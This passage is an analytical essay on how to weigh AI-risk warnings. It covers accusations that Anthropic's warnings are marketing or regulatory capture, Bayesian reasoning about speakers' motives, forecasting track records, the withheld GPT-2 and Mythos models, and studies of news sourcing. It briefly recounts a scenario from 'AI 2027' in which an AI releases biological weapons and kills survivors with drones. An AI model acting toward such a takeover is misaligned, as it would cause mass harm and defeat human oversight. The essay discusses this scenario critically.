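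The prospectus is also a sales document, though an unusual one. Few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could cause human extinction, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). But in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings at the University of Florida, notes that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks, and investors will find it harder to sue a company for hiding a danger it disclosed. So the sentence about extinction did Anthropic little harm and may have protected it from lawsuits.

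The newsletter writer thezvi, who read the whole S-1 that Anthropic filed for its share sale, thought the company had played the danger down "quite a lot" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The filing mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Lawyers probably influenced the wording more than marketers did. Still, if Anthropic's warnings were marketing, the share sale would have been the time to use them.

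### The charge that Anthropic wants friendly rules

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", made a related accusation on X on 14 October 2025, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules that govern it bent in its own favour. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

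Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. 404 Media quotes Clark calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark had also written that companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

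Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like, which lets them keep competitors out. As a hypothetical example, if a law required every AI developer to pay for a $20 million safety audit, Anthropic could cover the cost with about four hours of its second-quarter revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to close.

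Regulatory capture is a real possibility, and it depends on the details of the rules. An audit that only the largest developers have to pass would spare start-ups, whereas a licence for anyone who trains a model would protect Anthropic from them. In September Amodei proposed independent monitors, safety standards shared among democracies, and ways of getting Chinese companies to comply. He committed Anthropic to the monitors at once. According to thezvi, the company will take the other steps to slow down only if its competitors do too. A firm seeking capture would take that position, but so would a sincere firm afraid of being overtaken.

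The US government has not behaved like a captured regulator. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about how the military could use the models, so it is only indirect evidence about the warnings. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, connected the two in Fortune (2026), arguing that companies that invest trillions in something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to intervene.

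Huang has suggested several motives for the warnings. In January he asked whether people who took end-of-the-world stories to governments wanted "to create regulations to suffocate startups". When the interviewer asked whether he meant regulatory capture, he said he did not know, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the AI 'doomer narrative'*. In September he suggested at the Goldman Sachs conference that the companies wanted customers to queue round the corner. Later that month he told CBS that they were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", as Hong (2026) reports in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. He has therefore suggested that the warnings are meant to bring more regulation, less regulation or more customers. Any of these motives could be real in some cases, but people who look for a selfish motive will usually find one, whatever the company does.

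### Sincere people with something to gain

The argument that AI could cause extinction did not originate as company marketing. Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Yudkowsky and Soares work for a nonprofit. Hinton had left Google by the time he began warning in public, and Coxon left Anthropic ten weeks before its shares started trading.

Companies can still benefit from an argument that somebody else came up with. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a September discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec thought that many researchers and executives were honestly worried, but that the warnings also let companies show off, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Investors might even take danger as a sign that a company is ahead. Sean O'Kane replied that the summer's incidents, including the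 Hugging Face break-in, did not look like polished publicity, but more like the work of companies that did not fully understand their own models.

They can both be right, because "marketing" has two meanings here. It can mean that a warning happens to benefit the company, which may well be accurate even if the warning is sincere and true. It can also mean that the company issues warnings in order to sell, and that claim needs evidence of intent. Serazio leaves intention open and Seymour concedes sincerity, so neither has shown that the warnings are marketing in the sense that would make them dishonest.

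A better reason for suspicion is that the companies' actions do not match their words. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Reuters reports Anthropic's statement that safety received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July. These facts are good evidence that the companies will not give up much voluntarily. They are weaker evidence about what the staff believe, because someone who expects a less careful rival to build the same technology may both fear it and race to build it. Coxon said this was the attitude at Anthropic.

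Gary Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but he did not dismiss the account as a sales pitch. He called it a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on dangerous thinking inside the two companies. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him and warns left-leaning readers against dismissing Coxon by reflex, because the writer thinks that reaction fits too easily with what they already believe about the industry.

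### How much a motive should count

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high. An executive who gains from sounding alarmed would give a warning 80% of the time if the risk were high and 60% of the time if it were low. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 such situations, the risk is high in 100, and the executive warns in 80 of those. It is low in the other 900, and the executive warns in 540. So 80 of the 620 warnings are correct, and hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 13%.

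Suppose instead the speaker loses something by warning, perhaps a job or a valuable stake, and would warn 50% of the time if the risk were high but only 5% of the time if it were low. In the same 1,000 situations, this speaker gives 50 correct warnings and 45 mistaken ones, so a listener who hears a warning should put the chance that the risk is high at about 53%. This speaker is less likely than the executive to warn in either case, but the warning is stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low.

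If an executive would warn 80% of the time whether the risk is high or low, the warning carries no information, and a listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the risk is high should still think so. The listener should lower that estimate only if the executive is more likely to warn when the risk is low, which is hard to imagine. So suspecting that a company is only trying to sell something can justify ignoring its warning, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe, though people who say "it's just marketing" often treat it that way.

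Similarly, American courts sometimes accept a second-hand statement that was against the speaker's own interest, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

It is harder to say which statements about AI go against the speaker's interest, since that depends on whether fear helps sell AI. If it does, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% resembles the executive's warning. His admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence does not, because it undercuts the company's image as the careful one. In an interview covered by CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. That remark is a mixed case, because it damages the industry but makes Anthropic look good for admitting the problem.

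A speaker's motive also matters only to the extent that the listener relies on the speaker's word. Suppose a roofer says that a house needs a new roof. If the owner has nothing else to go on, the roofer's profit is a fair reason to get a second opinion. If the roofer shows the owner a rotten beam in the attic, the profit no longer matters, because the owner can see the beam. It would be a fallacy to conclude that the roof is sound because roofers make money from repairs.

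The Hugging Face break-in happened regardless of who benefits from talking about it. The claim that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years depends more on the speaker's word, so a listener may fairly discount it if the speaker has an interest in making it. Bostrom's argument is in between, because outsiders can examine its steps but can't always settle whether they are right.

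### What the other speakers have to gain

Huang has more money at stake than almost anyone. At the conference where he dismissed Coxon's warnings, he also repeated his forecasts that Nvidia's revenue could grow 70% the next year and that the world would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning*. Four days later, Nvidia's shares fell 3.15% in response to the call for a slowdown, a one-day loss of about $170 billion for a company worth $5.3 trillion.

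TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports that in January Huang called executives who ask for regulation "deeply conflicted" because "they're obviously CEOs". Huang was himself a chief executive, asking for no new regulation. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka kıyamet senaryoları gerçekçi değil, 2030'da dünyanın sonu gelmeyecek*, a Turkish report, describes CBS asking him about Nvidia's commercial interest. He answered that the company's success depends on safe products, which any AI company could say.

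The same calculation works for reassurance. Suppose a chip executive would reassure the public 95% of the time if the risk were low and 90% of the time if it were high. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was high should lower that only to about 9.5% after hearing the reassurance. Huang's 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 is also a far more confident claim than any Hubinger made, so it needs more support. Huang's interests are mixed, though. Nvidia was reported in September to be in talks to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

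Investors were on both sides of the dispute over regulatory capture. Sacks, a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of harming start-ups, which venture capitalists make their money from. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Hoffman's disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give his praise.

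The Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that Tristan Harris co-founded, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) mentions the grant because the documentary *The AI Doc* presented Harris as standing between the doomers and the enthusiasts. The film's producers say Harris was the one who first approached them about generative AI. Viewers should have known about the grant. It is a reason to doubt that Harris is neutral, but it doesn't refute anything he says in the film. Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", also has an interest.

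Groups that call the warnings hype also need supporters. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accuses the industry of self-promotion. The article is on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign, and the page has a donation button at the top. And some of the most extreme warnings come from people with hardly any money. Weiss-Blatt describes the protest group Stop AI, whose slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All", as a loose organisation of volunteers without the billionaire donors behind many other groups.

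People who resign can gain from speaking out too. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups among the rewards, but adds that these do not invalidate the warnings. A researcher who resigns also gives up a salary at one of the most valuable companies in the world, so it is not obvious whether resigning would leave them better off financially.

Townhall went further and accused Coxon of "questionable motives". The site said that he had received scholarships from nonprofits funded by "anti-AI philanthropists", and that his resignation coincided suspiciously with a *Wall Street Journal* exclusive and instant promotion by campaign groups. The article names neither the scholarships nor the donors. It also describes today's AI as a complex series of "if, then" trees, which is not how neural networks work and suggests that nobody checked the article carefully.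 Planning a resignation with a newspaper is normal for someone who wants the public to hear about it. If the scholarships are real, they would be a reason to ask whether Coxon already held these views when he joined the industry. They would not affect his report of what his colleagues believed, which Hubinger and Marks confirmed while still employed by Anthropic.

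## What past forecasts and warnings show about whom to believe

Readers can also judge a source by how its earlier forecasts turned out. People have been making public claims about AI for years, and many can now be checked because the dates they gave have passed. This is useful when a forecaster's motives are unclear, because whether a forecast came true doesn't depend on what the forecaster stood to gain.

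### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ann gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam by December, and Bob gives 95%. If the system passes, Ann scores (0.7 – 1)² = 0.09 and Bob scores 0.0025. If it fails, Ann scores 0.49 and Bob scores 0.9025. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. One forecast shows very little, so scorers average over many. Squaring the gap penalizes overconfidence heavily, and forecasters get the best long-run average by giving honest probabilities.

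This kind of scoring doesn't work for extinction. If Hubinger's estimate is taken as exactly 10% and humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger scores 0.01 and LeCun, who said less than 0.01%, gets a better score of almost exactly zero. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The lower forecast therefore gets the better score whenever there is anyone to calculate it, and a forecaster who cared only about the score would say zero whatever they believed. Surviving a single year is even weaker evidence against Hubinger's forecast than surviving the decade, because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is only about 1% a year.

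Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if they win. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet is a sign that both men mean what they say, but if Caplan wins, that would be weak evidence about what happens after 2030.

### Who saw the recent progress coming

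Forecasts of what AI can do are much easier to check. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that steers people towards work on AI risk, and had argued in 2025 that AI might match people at most tasks by 2030. The general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

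| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI solves a major open maths problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 | the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic, about $65 billion |
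| Todd (August 2025) | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd had also put the chance of AI solving such a maths problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%, a forecast with a very poor Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

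The leaders look much worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger. By August the site had settled five predictions and found one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site logs "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the boldest, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. Neither way of counting is wrong, but a reader who saw only one would get a poor idea of how far to trust Amodei.

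Todd's 18 months also favored people who expected fast AI progress more than most periods would, because progress sped up. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will be right during a boom, even after being wrong for decades.

### The forecasting tournament

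A fairer test gives everyone the same questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, did this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts over four months and rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives the experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Debating the question barely narrowed the gap.

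By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6%. Treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, these give average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

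The worried experts appear to have beaten the superforecasters on AI, but they did worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much machinery would be built to capture carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts seem to have expected technology in general to move fast, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

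The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The best forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the worst. This is a weak test because it included only a few questions on AI. More of the questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

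### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who warned of disaster often predicted fast progress too, and they have mostly been right about the progress. This raises the question of whether to believe them about the disaster.

The best reason to revise a sceptic's extinction estimate when AI advances faster than they expected is that capability is the first of the four questions on which extinction depends. Someone who thought powerful AI was a century away had a good reason not to worry, and has now lost it. How much their estimate should change depends on how much they relied on that reason. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving this century, and extinction about a 1% chance if it did. If powerful AI were certain to arrive, their estimate would rise to just under 1%, still less than a third of the experts' figure. But if they had given powerful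 AI only a 10% chance of arriving, the same correction would raise their estimate to 3.8%, and they would no longer disagree with the experts. It therefore matters a lot why a sceptic's estimate was low, which a list of their correct and incorrect forecasts won't show.

Knowing what a machine can do is different from knowing what effects it will have. In 2016 Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years, but they didn't. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes him explaining that hospitals did more scans when scans got cheaper, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, a radiologist who disliked people and did nothing but read scans. About a hundred approved AI systems now interpret scans, so he was partly right about the technology, though much too early, but he was wrong about hospitals.

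Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes the same distinction for the industry as a whole. Those who said AI would get much better quickly "have clearly been correct", but the growth and job losses they expected have not arrived. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, and had forecast this. The lack of such effects is fair evidence against people who predicted upheaval by now. It is weaker evidence about extinction, which in most accounts comes from systems more capable than today's and would not show up beforehand in employment figures.

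Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND. In the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he argues that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because each one depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. He is right about the assumptions, but a forecast of 0% also needs some, about what capable systems won't do and what governments will manage to stop. He and his colleagues also wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* more usefully suggests examining the paths by which a disaster could happen instead of arguing about the probability.

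A very good forecast can still depend on an untestable step that is easy to miss. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would match people, based on how much computing power that would take and how fast the industry was acquiring it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that nearly every premise held up, including the one that more computing power would keep producing better AI. Yet Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. A careful forecast with good premises can miss by that much on capability alone, so one that adds assumptions about motives, weapons and politics should have even wider error bars.

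Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the doomers' predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". This is false for their predictions about capabilities. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which was meant to be an aggressive scenario. Mock's complaint about politics is stronger. He thinks the doomers expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments, and did not foresee a government that would punish Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models as it liked.

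### Two models that their makers held back

A warning about a particular product is easier to judge in hindsight than one about the coming century. OpenAI gave such a warning in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text with several convincing paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse, though it said it was not sure that withholding the model was right. Newspapers reduced this to an AI "too dangerous to release", and many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

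OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model is unlikely to have prevented the misuse it warned of, because two recent Brown University graduates built and published their own copy in August and no flood of abuse followed. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, though a hedged one, but a good warning about language models in general, since people now use GPT-2's successors for every misuse OpenAI listed. OpenAI never said how likely the harm was or when it would occur, so nobody can give the warning a Brier score, and the company's admirers and critics can both keep citing the episode.

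Anthropic's warning in April 2026 was more specific. The company said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations so that they could repair their systems first. The group included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

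The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. Others thought Anthropic had exaggerated. By May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) was reporting this view, though one of its sources said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than its predecessors and so lowered the barrier to entry. Rob Wiblin put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, a reply to people who had called his own video on the model alarmist.

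In June the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the two claims separately:

- **Exploiting weaknesses.** Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some people had thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they were comparing an earlier version of Mythos, or using tests on which both models were already near the maximum.
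- **Finding weaknesses.** Here the evidence is murkier. Serious weaknesses recorded at 21 large organisations ran 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, so earlier models might have found many of them for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools, and Mythos found them one minor weakness along with four false positives.

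The first half of Anthropic's warning was accurate, but the second half may have been exaggerated. Epoch concludes that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". Nobody tested whether criminals would have done great damage with Mythos Preview if Anthropic had sold it to everyone in April. Anthropic restricted the model to prevent such damage, so, as with CFCs, the absence of damage does not show that the company exaggerated.

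### Alexander against Pinker

People who doubt the warnings also have track records. In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, criticized Steven Pinker's track record. He had challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, which Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates a spectator sport and argued that any money involved should depend on verifiable predictions, not on persuading an audience. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses our bodies as raw material.

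Alexander replied by listing Pinker's predictions. He says that in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 they argued at length about whether bigger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker and Marcus more than its abilities, while he and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities. Alexander predicted that GPT-4 and GPT-5 would overcome such errors. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models of that time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander answers that GPT-4 could add trophies and that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question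 about the equations of fluid flow.

Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising until it becomes omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that AI systems good at one thing tend to be good at the rest, and cites a study in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in their test scores. He compares Pinker's point to arguing that no machine can be bigger than a person because some people are tall and others are fat, even though a cruise ship is bigger than any person.

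That is a good reply to Pinker's doubts about progress, and he has partly conceded the point. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that he admits he underestimated both language models and how reckless companies would be in releasing them. But the cruise ship example does not address the point about experiment. A system far cleverer than any biologist might still have to grow things in a laboratory and wait, and how long that takes matters a great deal to any prediction that an AI will kill everybody with a virus.

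In November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quoted the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and kills the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and that the scenario's authors called 2027, then about six weeks away, their most likely year. But 2027 was their date for AI overtaking people, and the scenario sets the killing in mid-2030. If 2027 ends without AI overtaking people, that would count against their timing but would be almost no evidence about whether AI will later kill people. Going by Todd's estimate that events are moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, those it puts at the end of 2027 would fall somewhere between the spring of 2028 and early 2029.

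Alexander has the better record on the progress of AI, and Pinker was wrong about it more than once. Neither has a record on catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced remarks in which Pinker's main objection to the doom argument was that it adds "one dubious assumption after another". The assumption that AI would keep improving has held up. The others have not yet been tested, and GPT-4's ability to count trophies does not oblige readers who find them dubious to change their minds.

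### Why a record can mislead

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence an outsider can get. The philosopher Alice Huang's *Track Records* explains why they are hard to use. An expert publishes only a fraction of their beliefs, and laypeople seldom look up even those. Even with a chemist's complete past opinions, most of us couldn't tell which were correct. A top scientist may have a poor record because they attempt only very hard questions. Experts also tend to share their more controversial beliefs, because the safe ones attract little interest.

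People in the AI debate often judge a source by selected examples. Alexander chose which of Pinker's remarks to revisit, and Pinker chose the most lurid page of *AI 2027*. Hinton's forecast about radiologists appears on a conservative news site and in the Forecast Ledger, while the decades in which he was right about neural networks and most of his field was wrong make a less interesting story. Sources also select from their own records. Todd is unusual in publishing his 7%, but he still chose which forecasts to include in his review. Registering answers to a fixed list of questions beforehand, as the tournament did, mostly prevents this.

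Luck is harder to correct for. If 1,000 commentators each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them would get all ten right, and that commentator would get the media attention. Schmidt's forecast about mathematics was strikingly accurate, but when many people make forecasts, we would expect somebody to get one right by chance.

Huang's main result comes from a computer simulation in which scientists estimate how biased a coin is. Each one tosses it, updates their opinion with some error, and is scored on predicting the next toss. In one version, they rank each other by score but form their opinions alone. In the other, they also adopt, to varying degrees, the opinions of those with the best scores. Even though everyone could see everyone's record, the second community ended up less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because it settled too early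 on the views of a few people.

The simulation concerns scientists and coins, and Huang does not apply it to AI. Still, people who forecast AI read the same few successful forecasters, and many have moved their own dates closer after seeing those forecasters be right. If most of the field now copies *AI 2027*, then most other forecasts will also do well the next time it does, and an outsider will learn much less from comparing records.

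## How journalists choose and label their sources

Few readers look up an expert's past forecasts. They usually encounter experts in news stories, after a journalist has decided whom to call, how much of the answer to print, and whether to introduce the speaker as an "AI expert", an "insider" or a "critic". Researchers study these decisions through content analysis, in which they count who appears in a large set of articles and classify the articles' tone.

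### Who gets quoted

In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined how British news outlets covered AI. Nielsen, a member of the team, later wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry and 17% were academics. The study was done four years before ChatGPT was released, and a count of sources cannot show whether reporters questioned what those sources told them.

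The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% who had ties to companies received 65% of the mentions, though only 18% of the academic citations. In each country, ten people accounted for at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the academics had none. An academic's citation count made no detectable difference to how often the outlets mentioned them.

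Journalists gave the team some reasons for this. Companies' press officers email them constantly, and they call sources who speak well again. Some reporters admitted reusing quotations from other people's articles, so one appearance leads to several more. The link with industry could also arise because companies like to hire academics who are already famous. The researchers searched only for people with a university email address who listed AI or a related technical field on Google Scholar. That left out people who worked only for companies, and probably most of the linguists, lawyers and sociologists who study AI.

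In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat does not say how many articles were in the sample or give a comparable figure for coverage of other industries. Journalists presumably quote many insiders when they write about any industry.

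Barakat points out that the paper called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". Barakat thinks the word "outside" implies that real expertise is in companies. A reporter might equally mean it as a compliment, to tell readers that the professor has no stake in the product.

Such labels may not affect readers much. In an experiment in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people read a scientist's claim and another person's disagreement with it. They believed the claim slightly less when the person disagreeing was an expert on the subject (average rating 5.94, against 6.24 otherwise). Whether that person had a conflict of interest made no measurable difference to belief.

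Companies are less dominant in coverage of AI's risks. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 texts about AI that six Spanish newspapers published in the year after ChatGPT's release, and noted who was speaking wherever the word "risk" appeared. Journalists themselves made up 28.6% of the voices, followed by governments and regulators (25.6%), companies (21.5%) and academics (15.9%). Ordinary people and charities together made up about 8%. The search missed any warning that used another word, such as "danger". The counts also contain a mistake, since they list 282 passages in *El Confidencial* where "risk" referred to AI but only 111 that contained the word at all.

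### Hype or caution

Scholars disagree about whether the press is too excited about AI or too gloomy. Nielsen thinks that industry mostly leads the coverage and that journalists often take companies' claims at face value. He cites a review of 30 studies that found largely positive coverage with an economic slant, and a Canadian team that found few critical voices. Weiss-Blatt complains that journalists give prominence to claims about extinction because frightening stories sell. Most of the research Nielsen relies on predates ChatGPT, and he accepts that British headlines since then have swung between promise and imminent danger.

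Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found little hype even before ChatGPT. They read 208 articles about AI that appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Grand promises were rare, usually a sentence or two from somebody involved in developing the product, and it was more common for articles to say that AI had disappointed expectations. The tone varied greatly with who was quoted:

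| People quoted | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People counted as having a stake include university researchers describing systems they are building. An article's subject may decide both its sources and its tone, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the company and a reporter covering a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. The table therefore does not prove that quoting a vendor makes an article more favourable. Among *New York Times* articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still dwelt on costs because the reporters added their own criticism, compared with 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

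João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen read coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring assumption that AI is unavoidable but that nobody knows where it will lead. All three newspapers compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that treating AI as inevitable serves the big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more room to people who want to resist it. He and Smit interpreted themes, so their work does not show how many articles were cautious.

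The largest comparison suggests that some of the caution has little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to sum up the lesson of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. The lesson was more likely to be cautionary in North American articles, and about 33% of them were negative in tone, compared with 13–15% elsewhere. But in a separate set of 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or not at all, about 41% of the North American ones were negative, so North American newspapers were less negative about AI than about other subjects.

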